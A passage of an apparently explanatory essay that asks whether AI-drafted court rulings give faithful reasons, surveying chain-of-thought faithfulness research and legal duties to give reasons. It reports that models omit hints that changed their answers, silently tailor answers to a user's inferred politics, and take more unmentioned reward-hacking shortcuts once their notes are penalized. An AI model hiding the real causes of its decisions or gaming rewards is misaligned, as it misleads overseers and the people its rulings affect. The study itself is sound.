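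Reasons are plausible if readers find them convincing, which is roughly what Volokh's panel of retired judges would measure. Whether they are faithful depends on what happened inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. Such an explanation can still leave out most of the model's internal calculations.

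Barez and colleagues list four requirements for the notes, or "chain of thought", that a model writes before it answers. Suppose the notes in the deposit case say that the stain is large. That step is relevant only if changing it to "the stain is small" could change the ruling. The ruling must also depend on the reasoning in the notes and not on something else, such as the landlord's name. The notes must be complete, so they have to include every critical cause. Finally, the reasoning should be sound, although Barez and colleagues are less strict about this because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. In this sense, the mistaken judge who relied on an imaginary statute wrote a faithful opinion, and the prejudiced judge wrote a plausible but unfaithful one.

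### Testing the order of the parties

The main test of faithfulness uses a cue that should not matter. In the deposit case, the cue could be the order in which the two sides' papers appear in the prompt. As Suttle and Lillis found, this order can change the winner. To test faithfulness as well, a court would proceed as follows:

1. It gives the model the file with the tenant's papers first and records the ruling, say for the tenant.
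2. It gives the model the same file with the landlord's papers first.
3. If the tenant wins again, it sets the case aside, because the order made no visible difference.
4. If the landlord now wins, it checks whether the reasons mention the order of the papers.

Suppose the court does this with 200 deposit files. The ruling changes in 30 of them, and the reasons mention the order in six of those 30. Then

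faithfulness rate = changed rulings whose reasons mention the cue / all changed rulings = 6 / 30 = 20%

The other 24 opinions probably cite wear and tear and the burden of proof, like any other opinion. A reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the order of the papers had determined the outcome.

The court would also have to allow for chance, because a model can give different answers to the same file. If eight of the 200 rulings change when the court runs each file twice without altering it, then perhaps eight of the 30 changes have nothing to do with the order. In those cases, an opinion would not be unfaithful for leaving out the order, because the order had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the temperature to zero or repeating each run many times.

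A good result also applies only to the cue that researchers thought to test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that researchers have to design each such test for a particular task or shortcut. A model that always disclosed the influence of the parties' order might still fail to disclose the influence of a landlord's rudeness.

### Measurements since 2023

Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team always put the correct multiple-choice option in the same position, which led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to favour that position. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

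Those models were not built to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Anthropic tested two that were, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its notes 25% of the time and DeepSeek 39%, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Notes that left out the hint tended to be longer than notes that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not a sign of an honest one.

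Young then gave similar hints to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, a hint changed the answer. The notes acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

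The type of hint made a big difference. The table leaves out the hint that reordered the answer options and adds a rough courtroom equivalent for each of the others.

| Hint in the question | Rough equivalent in the deposit case | Notes acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | A remark that the model already ruled for the landlord | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | A remark that a senior judge would rule for the landlord | 53.9% |
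| A data tag gives this answer | A tag in the file that reads "landlord" | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | A notice of which result the reviewers will approve | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | A leaked draft of the ruling | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates appeal to consistency and authority, which courts have legitimate reasons to care about. A judge may follow an earlier ruling or a respected colleague, but should say so, because the losing party could then argue that the earlier case was different.

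Such percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost double Anthropic's figure. The difference is probably due to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possibly updates to the model. Scoring the same notes with a second method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The studies all found that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer, but they do not support a single figure for how often this happens.

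Of the hints, the reordered options are the closest match to the order of the parties. They changed only 186 answers in 5,976 attempts (about 3%), too few for firm conclusions. A keyword search in Young's companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found no mention of the pattern in either the notes or the final answer in 38% of those cases, the highest share for any hint. The search covered only the words "pattern" and "sequence", so it could easily have missed mentions that were worded differently.

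In all these tests, the hint was part of the question. But a model that works for a court might also pick up a judge's sympathies while searching the judge's emails or old notes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of influence in 15 models. In one scenario, the model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue revealed the user's political preference. The cue either stated the preference outright or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. It appeared either in the user's message or in a search result.

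Gema and colleagues counted how often the models' notes recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. For all 15 models, the notes recorded this less often when the preference came from a search or had to be inferred than when it was in the user's message. The rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower for search results than for user messages, and telling the models that someone would monitor their notes did not reliably close the gap. A judge whose assistant can read old emails therefore has particular reason to worry that it will tailor a draft to the judge's own leanings without recording this in its notes.

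Researchers have also found unfaithful notes without planting any cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions with a different argument each time. A court could ask the model whether the stain goes beyond fair wear and tear and, in a separate run, whether the stain is within fair wear and tear. If the model answers yes to both, at least one set of reasons is suspect. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in that study, but not entirely faithful.

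### What the parties would see

The parties to a case would normally receive the opinion but not the notes. In 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint, Young searched both texts for words connected with it.

| Hint-related words appear in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both notes and answer | 32.4% |
| Notes only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B is an extreme example. Its notes contained such words in 93% of cases, but none of its 819 final answers did. These results probably exaggerate the problem for courts, because the prompt asked the models to select an option without asking for a full account of their reasons, which a court could request. Still, it would be wise for a court that wants to check an opinion to keep the notes.

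The reasoning a model generates before it answers may be unavailable. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. OpenAI charged for between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, on average, but released only a summary of it. With the simplest prompt, the summary was empty half the time.

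### When the model needs its notes

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Similarly, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which the written reasoning had a stronger influence on the answer in problems that required more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. Larger models without that training often bypassed their written reasoning.

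Suppose the landlord in the deposit case also claims 14 months of unpaid rent, with interest and several part payments. A model may have to write down intermediate sums and use them to work out the total. If someone changes one of those sums, the total will probably change too. But the model could form a view of the stain as soon as it has read the file, and then write three pages of reasoning that don't affect its decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a 2026 study of such "performative" reasoning, in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

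If this carries over to legal work, a model's notes will be most reliable for calculations and complicated timelines, which a clerk can check anyway, and least reliable for judgments such as whether a stain is ordinary wear, where the parties most need to know the real reason. The studies did not test deposit disputes, so this is an inference. A court could test it by asking the model to rule with and without notes. If the rulings are always the same, the notes probably have little effect on them.

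Even in mathematics, a model's notes can differ from the calculation that produced its answer. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in one step and silently correct it later. For example, a model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the notes.

### Google's accidental experiment

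Developers train models partly by rewarding good results. Sometimes a model earns the reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. Penalizing these shortcuts can also change what the model writes about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's notes. Between the start and end of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the notes, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Someone who read only the notes might have wrongly concluded that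 the model was behaving much better.

If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the notes were hidden from the grading, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

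The same thing could happen to a model that writes legal opinions. Suppose its developer pays lawyers to rate drafts, and the lawyers mark down any draft that mentions the landlord's rudeness. Training on these ratings will remove the mentions. It may also remove the bias, but it doesn't have to, because a biased draft can score just as well if it leaves the rudeness out. Training a model to pass Volokh's test would also reward leaving out the real reason, since a panel is unlikely to be persuaded by an opinion that attributes its result to the order of the papers.

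Developers have to train models to write opinions that suit readers, because an opinion that readers dislike is of little use to a court. They can leave the model's notes out of this training and keep them for later checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn that rewarding models for mentioning hints might train them to do only that, instead of accurately reporting what influenced them. An opinion could then end with a standard list of possible influences, most of which had no effect on that case.

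### Two studies of human rights cases

Two 2026 studies used cases from the European Court of Human Rights to compare the reasons behind a model's predictions with what lawyers regard as good reasons. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a small language model, LEGAL-BERT, to predict from the text of a case whether the court had found a violation. LEGAL-BERT cannot write an opinion explaining its prediction, so the researchers used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract the fragments of text that had most influenced it.

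They checked the fragments in two ways. First, they gave the model only the fragments, to see whether it remained confident in its prediction. Then they deleted the fragments from the full text, to see whether its confidence fell. MaRC scored 0.61 on the first check and 0.78 on the second, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for a method that chose fragments at random. ISR scored much higher than the random method only on the second check, with 0.62.

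A legal expert then read the fragments from ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. The expert judged whether the fragments supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one. ISR's fragments failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were broken pieces of text, such as "stated that, based" or a date cut in half. A second expert, who knew that the court had found a violation, picked out whole paragraphs that formed a coherent story and were far more often sufficient.

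MaRC's fragments were therefore fairly faithful but implausible, the opposite of a persuasive opinion that hides what decided the case. The sample was only ten cases, the model was of an older kind, and a different check of faithfulness ranked ISR above MaRC. But the result suggests that an accurate account of what determined a model's decision may look nothing like a legal argument, so requiring reasons that lawyers recognize could lead developers to make explanations less faithful.

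Raina and colleagues studied written reasoning instead. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases about freedom of expression and asked it to assess each one and predict whether the court had found a violation. One prompt gave little guidance, another contained an expert's step-by-step method, and the third had the model derive a method from the court's official guide. Three senior law students compared the results with the court's assessment and scored each step for comprehensiveness out of 5.

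| Prompt | Average comprehensiveness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's method | 4.45 | 77% |
| Method from the official guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predicting a violation | – | 77% |

The expert's method improved the reasoning but not the predictions. Across 60 scored assessments, comprehensiveness averaged 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong. The correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was only 0.08, so a reader could not have used the quality of the reasoning to tell which predictions to trust.

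The study was too small to rule out a moderate link. Even if all 60 assessments were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.18 and 0.33. But the assessments came from only 22 cases, and the court had found no violation in about five of them. The study also did not test faithfulness, because a model can accurately report thorough reasoning that led it to a wrong prediction.

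In one case, a dispute about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, the model's stated reasons did not match its result. The model wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the restriction unlawful. That finding would have been enough for a violation, but the model went on to the later steps without deciding the case on that ground. A careful reader can spot such a mismatch much more easily than a hidden cause behind a consistent opinion.

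### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find such causes by examining a model's internal calculations. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers close to 36 and 60. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. The description was plausible but left out the lookup table.

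In another example, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model's notes looked like a normal derivation, but the internal trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it. A judge who picks the winner and then looks for a premise to support that choice does much the same. Nobody could have established from the notes alone that the model had worked backwards, because a model that had worked forwards and made a mistake could have written the same lines.

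Interpretability can therefore confirm or refute a specific suspicion, at least in short problems. It could become a useful check on a court's program, for example by showing whether information about a landlord's manners affects the part of the calculation that settles the case. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems don't have. The arithmetic and trigonometry examples are also far simpler than a ruling based on a lease, two sets of papers and a disputed stain. They don't show that researchers could list every important cause of such a ruling, which they would have to do to certify an explanation as faithful. Other methods meant to explain a model, including those that developers offer to satisfy legal duties, need the same kind of check before a court relies on them.

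### Rationalization or incomplete reporting

An opinion that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being a rationalization. Suppose that seeing the landlord's papers first leads the model to give more weight to the argument that a stain is an accident, and that argument decides the case. The opinion states the argument but not why it seemed so strong. The stated reason still contributed to the result. If the model had instead decided for the landlord because of the order of the papers and then looked for an argument, the opinion would be a rationalization. The standard test scores both opinions as unfaithful.

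Zaman and Srivastava argue that many results in this field show only that models report their reasons incompletely. In their main experiments with three small models, the model's notes left out the hint in at least 80% of the answers that followed one. When they replaced those notes with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so those notes had affected the answer even though they left out the hint. In the remaining cases, the model gave the same answer without the notes, which is evidence that they had not affected it.

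Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many sets of notes for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model had left the hint out of its shorter account. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model with only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>) of mentioning it at least once in 16. A litigant gets only one opinion, which at that rate would omit the hint nine times out of ten. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual markers.

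Zaman and Srivastava's strongest argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates influence that passes through the notes from influence that bypasses them. In the deposit case, a court could take the notes the model wrote when the landlord's papers came first and attach them to the file with the tenant's papers first. If the landlord still wins, the notes carry some of the influence, even if they never mention the order. They found that notes which omitted a hint could still carry part of its effect. Barez and colleagues accept that the standard test can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

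The evidence supports both descriptions. The trigonometry example is a clear rationalization, while many of the notes that Zaman and Srivastava examined were incomplete but had some effect. Nobody has measured how common each is in legal rulings. Human judges also give incomplete reasons, as the experiments with the war crimes appeal showed.

The difference matters to the losing party. If a ruling for the tenant rested on missing proof, a dated photograph of a spotless carpet may change it. If the missing proof was a rationalization, the model may give a different reason for the same ruling, as the prejudiced judge would. A court could test this by adding such a photograph to a sample of old files and counting how often the result changes.

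## What the law requires of a reasoned decision

Suppose the tenant loses the deposit case and believes that the reasons in the opinion are not the ones that decided it. Almost anywhere, the tenant could appeal on the ground that the reasons are wrong in law. In many countries, the tenant could also complain that the court gave too few reasons. It is much harder to complain that the reasons are legally sound but are not the real basis for the decision, because most legal duties to give reasons were designed for other problems.

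### The right to a reasoned judgment in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, guarantees a fair hearing. The article does not mention reasons for a decision, but the European Court of Human Rights has long treated them as part of a fair hearing.

In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that national courts must state their grounds clearly enough for the accused to make effective use of a right of appeal. A military appeal court had convicted an air force captain of disclosing secrets about a guided missile. Its members had voted on a list of questions, and their answers contained the grounds for the conviction, but the president left the questions out when he read the judgment aloud. The captain had five days to appeal to a higher court, so he filed a single page that named the relevant provision and little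 else. He received the questions and answers seven weeks after the judgment, when he could no longer add to his appeal, and the higher court rejected it as too vague. The European Court found a violation.

A court can meet the duty to give reasons without answering every argument. In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), a law graduate who worked as a nurse had sued for three million pesetas in fees that he said he was owed for advising a client and carrying out searches before a land purchase. The trial judge found no proof of the work. The appeal court adopted the trial judge's reasons and added that nothing showed he had acted as counsel in the related court proceedings, though he had never claimed to have done so. The European Court of Human Rights said that fuller reasons might have been desirable but unanimously found no violation, because an appeal court may simply endorse the lower court's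 reasons.

Courts must give more attention to arguments that could decide the case. *Lack of reasoning of a tax court regarding the basic claim* reports a later ruling against Spain, in a case where a court had left it unclear whether it had considered a taxpayer's potentially decisive argument. In the deposit case, a court could therefore ignore the tenant's remark that the carpet was ugly, but it would need to address the argument that the landlord had to prove when the stain appeared.

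A duty to give reasons is harder to apply to juries, since most of them give none. Belgian jurors used to be told before deliberating that the law did not require them to explain how they became convinced. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010, reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu), a jury had convicted Taxquet of murdering a former minister after a trial of eight defendants that lasted more than two months. The jury answered 32 questions, of which only four concerned him, and the wording was the same for every defendant. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries need not give reasons, but it held that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Taxquet could not tell from these questions which evidence had "ultimately caused the jury" to answer yes.

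That phrase seems to require the true cause of the verdict, but the safeguards that the court accepts would not reveal it. In an earlier French case, the court had accepted a jury's answers to 768 detailed questions as enough. A defendant can learn from such answers which facts the jury found, but not why the jurors believed one witness and not another. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights again accepted a jury verdict without reasons because other safeguards made it understandable.

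The Strasbourg court cannot overturn a national judgment. It awarded Taxquet 4,000 euros, and a Belgian law allowed him to ask for his trial to be reopened. By then Belgium had also begun requiring its assize courts, which try the most serious crimes, to state the main reasons for a verdict.

### English and Canadian courts

The leading English case is *English v Emery Reimbold* (2002), in which the Court of Appeal considered several complaints about inadequate reasons. According to the case summary *Judge’s Reasons Must Show How Reached*, a judgment must enable the appeal court to understand why the judge reached the decision. The judge need not list every factor that carried weight, but must identify the issues vital to the conclusion and explain how he or she resolved them. Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, quotes a 2023 High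 Court ruling that still relies on the case and describes the purpose of the duty as telling the losing party why they lost, so that they can consider an appeal.

A duty to give reasons has a further purpose, according to an earlier decision that the Legal Action Group quotes. It "concentrates the mind" and so makes a decision more likely to rest on the evidence. This assumes that judges work out their reasons before they finally decide, as in Liu's experiments with judges who wrote first.

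If the reasons are inadequate, an English appeal court may send the case back to the judge for clarification. The Court of Appeal has expressly encouraged this, according to *Adebowale v Peninsula Business Services Ltd*. It is cheaper than a new trial, but the judge then writes the extra reasons knowing that the decision is under attack, and nobody can easily check whether those reasons are the ones he or she had at the time or better ones added later. In other cases a retrial is necessary. Estates Gazette reports a land dispute in which the judge thought all the witnesses honest, although they contradicted one another, and never explained how he chose between their accounts. The Court of Appeal could not work out the answer from the papers, so it ordered a retrial.

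In *R. v. Sheppard* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada held that inadequate reasons are an error of law if they prevent an appeal court from meaningfully reviewing whether the decision is correct. The trial judge had convicted a carpenter of possessing stolen property and explained the verdict in one sentence, saying that he had considered the testimony, the burden on the prosecution and the credibility of the witnesses. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial.

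Under this practical test, poor reasons do not by themselves give anyone a right of appeal, and they do not matter if the record makes plain why the judge convicted. The Supreme Court of Canada also said that an appeal court that can explain the result to the parties may do so itself, without a new trial. The accused then receives reasons that may justify the conviction but come from judges who cannot know what the trial judge was thinking.

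### When reasons come too late

Canadian courts sometimes ask whether the reasons a judge gives are the ones that led to the decision. In *R. v. Teskey* (2007), the trial judge had announced guilty verdicts without explaining them and delivered written reasons more than 11 months later. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada presumed that judges carry out their sworn duties. To rebut that presumption, an appellant needs cogent evidence that would lead a reasonable person to see the reasons as "an after-the-fact justification of the verdict" rather than the reasoning that led to it.

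Teskey had such evidence in addition to the delay, which would not have been enough alone. The judge had visibly struggled to reach a verdict, had offered to reconsider it as soon as he announced it, and had ignored repeated requests for his reasons. The reasons he finally gave referred to events long after the verdict. The majority disregarded them, without having to find anything wrong with their arguments, and ordered a new trial. Three of the nine judges dissented.

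Ontario's Court of Appeal has since set aside a man's heroin-trafficking convictions because the trial judge took more than four years to release his reasons, according to Law Times' *Trafficking convictions tossed after trial judge takes four years to release reasons*. But it dismissed another appeal even though the trial judge had released extensively edited reasons two years later. The court presumes that reasons reflect the judge's actual reasoning, and judges-juges.ca's *Delayed and Edited Reasons* quotes it as calling that presumption strong but rebuttable.

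This rule catches clumsy rationalization better than skilful rationalization. The prejudiced judge in the deposit case writes a prompt, tidy opinion, so the landlord would find nothing in the record to use.

In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons from one side's submissions. Canada's Supreme Court disapproved but held that copying alone does not rebut the presumption of judicial integrity and impartiality. To rebut it, the appellant must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues independently. Copying can still leave the reasons inadequate. In a more recent case described in Law360's *‘Masterful advocacy’ in successful appeal*, a judge had adopted the prosecution's position without specifying which of its several arguments he accepted, and the appeal succeeded.

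The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). It criticized trial judges who adopt the winning lawyer's proposed findings word for word, but held that the findings still count as the judge's own. A judge who adopts a model's draft could rely on both rulings if they had actually thought about the case.

### Unexplained decisions in the United States

The United States has no general rule that courts must explain their decisions. After a civil trial without a jury, Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to state findings of fact and conclusions of law separately. If the findings are not detailed enough to review, an appeal court will usually send the case back for better ones. The rule does not cover most decisions on motions, which end many cases before trial.

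Higher courts have even more freedom to decide without giving reasons. A federal appeal court may affirm a judgment without writing an opinion, and the Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases a year without saying why. It also decides many emergency applications in brief, unexplained orders. Some states are stricter. California's constitution, for example, requires its appeal courts to give written reasons when they decide a case.

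Federal judges must state their reasons for a criminal sentence, but the reasons can be very brief. In *Chavez-Meza v. United States* (2018), a prisoner had become eligible for a shorter sentence and asked for 108 months instead of 135. The judge gave him 114, using a standard form to certify that they had considered the motion and the relevant factors. The Supreme Court held that this was enough in such a simple case. A tenant in an American small claims court may likewise get only an order for a sum of money, with no reasons given.

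### Why agencies cannot change their grounds

American law holds government agencies to a stricter rule than courts. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency itself gave. In that case, managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve the reorganization, refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other investors. It relied on principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers also argued that its special experience with such reorganizations justified the order. The Court would not consider this argument because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made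 the order.

The same opinion restates the opposite rule for courts. An appeal court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower court gave a wrong reason for it. The Court said the rules differ because of who is entitled to decide. An appeal court can settle a point of law itself, so returning the case would waste time. But Congress gave the Commission, not the courts, the power to make policy about reorganizations, and a judge who supplied a new policy ground would be exercising that power. For a similar reason, an appeal court cannot affirm on a ground that depends on a fact only a jury may find.

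Suppose the landlord wins the deposit case on the ground that "a stain can never count as fair wear and tear", which is wrong in law. The landlord's lawyer then points out that a statute puts the burden of proof on the tenant, who offered no evidence. If a trial court made the ruling, the appeal court could affirm it on this new ground, but if a housing agency made it, the reviewing court would normally have to send the case back, even if the new ground looked convincing.

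The agency could then make the same decision again. The Commission did so after *Chenery*, with reasons based on its experience, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Jackson protested in dissent that the Court was approving the same order it had earlier rejected. The *Chenery* rule therefore allows an agency to find better reasons for a result it already prefers, but the agency must adopt them officially instead of leaving its lawyers to supply them in court.

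The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar position in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names, and an official cancelled his citizenship because children of a foreign government's representatives do not acquire it by birth. The official had not dealt with strong arguments that this exception applies only when the parents have diplomatic privileges and immunities. The Court found the decision unreasonable. It held that when an official must give reasons, those reasons must justify the outcome to the person affected, and a justifiable outcome is not enough. A court reviewing the decision may read the reasons in light of the record, but may not write better ones to save it. The court normally returns the matter to the official, unless only one outcome is possible.

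Appeal courts routinely supply after-the-fact reasons for trial courts' decisions, but courts reviewing agency decisions generally refuse to accept such reasons. Neither practice depends on what the decision-maker was actually thinking. An agency that writes a sound reason into its decision satisfies *Chenery* even if its officials acted for a different one.

American courts question whether an agency's stated reason was its real one only in unusual cases. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. Documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held that the explanation was contrived and sent the decision back to the agency. It also said that courts should not normally inquire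 into officials' thinking without a strong showing of bad faith, and that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or similarly serious consequences for them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that provide suitable safeguards. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

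Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency had calculated a score for her. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the agency could have refused to explain the score and the bank would not have known how it was calculated.

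In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency must explain to her the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula is not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be useful, for example. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

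If a court's website issued the deposit ruling automatically, Article 22 would clearly be relevant, and the court would probably need a law that authorized the system and included safeguards. An AI-drafted ruling would usually fall outside the article because a judge decides. Under *SCHUFA*, there may be an exception if the judge draws strongly on the model's recommended result, but that case concerned a bank's use of a score, and extending it to a judge's use of a draft requires some argument.

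These rights apply only partly to courts. The GDPR covers courts, but data protection authorities may not supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. Member states may also restrict access rights to protect judicial independence and court proceedings. A separate directive covers personal data in criminal cases. Only individuals hold these rights, so the tenant could invoke them but a corporate landlord could not.

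### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

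The high-risk list includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. A tool that recommends who should get the deposit would normally qualify, but one that only removes names from published rulings would not. The Act also has exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

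According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems of this type will apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced that delay. The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, but the right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Read literally, that right therefore already applies, ahead of the high-risk rules.

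However, the postponed sections include the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a court could argue that Article 86 covers no systems yet. They also include the duty to tell people that such a system was involved in a decision about them. Even if the tenant already has a right to an explanation, there may be no duty yet to tell the tenant that a system was involved. Under the Act, people can complain to a supervisory authority, but its supervision must not interfere with courts' judicial work.

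### Supporting reasons and actual reasons

The duties differ in whether they concern how a decision was actually produced. Some require only supporting reasons, so a ruling would comply with them if its stated reasons were legally sound, even if those reasons did not produce it.

| Duty | Owed mainly to | Would the ruling comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 of the Convention | The parties and the public | Yes, as a rule |
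| *English v Emery Reimbold* | The parties and the appeal court | Yes, in practice |
| *Sheppard* | The parties, the public and the appeal court | Yes |
| Rule 52 findings | The parties and the appeal court | Yes |
| *Chenery* and *Vavilov* | The person affected and the reviewing court | Yes, if the agency gave those reasons itself |
| *Teskey* | The accused | No, given cogent evidence |
| *Department of Commerce* | The people affected and the reviewing court | No, given strong evidence of a pretext |
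| GDPR, Article 15 | The individual whose data the system used | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | No, if the explanation misstates the system's role |

The entry for English law is the most debatable. The duty to show "why" the judge decided seems to require a report of the judge's thinking, and a judge who knowingly gave false reasons would breach it. But appeal courts check whether the reasons deal with the vital issues, not whether they are true. Article 6 is similar, despite the remarks about causes in *Taxquet*. If evidence of bias emerged, the landlord could complain that the judge was not impartial, which is a separate ground from inadequate reasons.

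Under *Teskey* and *Department of Commerce*, the burden is on the person who doubts the stated reasons, and courts rarely let that person question the decision-maker. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have examined a cabinet member about how he reached a decision, just as they could not examine a judge. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, by contrast, the individual needs no evidence of a hidden ground, and the operator has to describe the actual procedure on request, whether or not it can do so accurately for a complex model.

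A single AI-drafted ruling could be subject to both kinds of duty. In the deposit case, an opinion explaining that the tenant failed to prove where the stain came from could satisfy Article 6 of the Convention. If the judge had relied on a model's recommendation, Article 86 of the AI Act might also entitle the tenant to a separate explanation of the model's role. The tenant would have no right to that explanation if the judge had decided alone, even out of dislike.

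## Whether an opaque system can meet a duty to explain

Suppose a court's website has run the deposit file through a language model and ordered that the landlord keep the 1,200 dollars. The tenant asks how the system reached that result. According to one argument, the court cannot tell him, because an explanation must give the real grounds of the decision, and here those are billions of multiplications and additions that nobody can read as reasons. Whatever the system writes about wear and tear would therefore not be an explanation.

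### Real grounds and unreadable numbers

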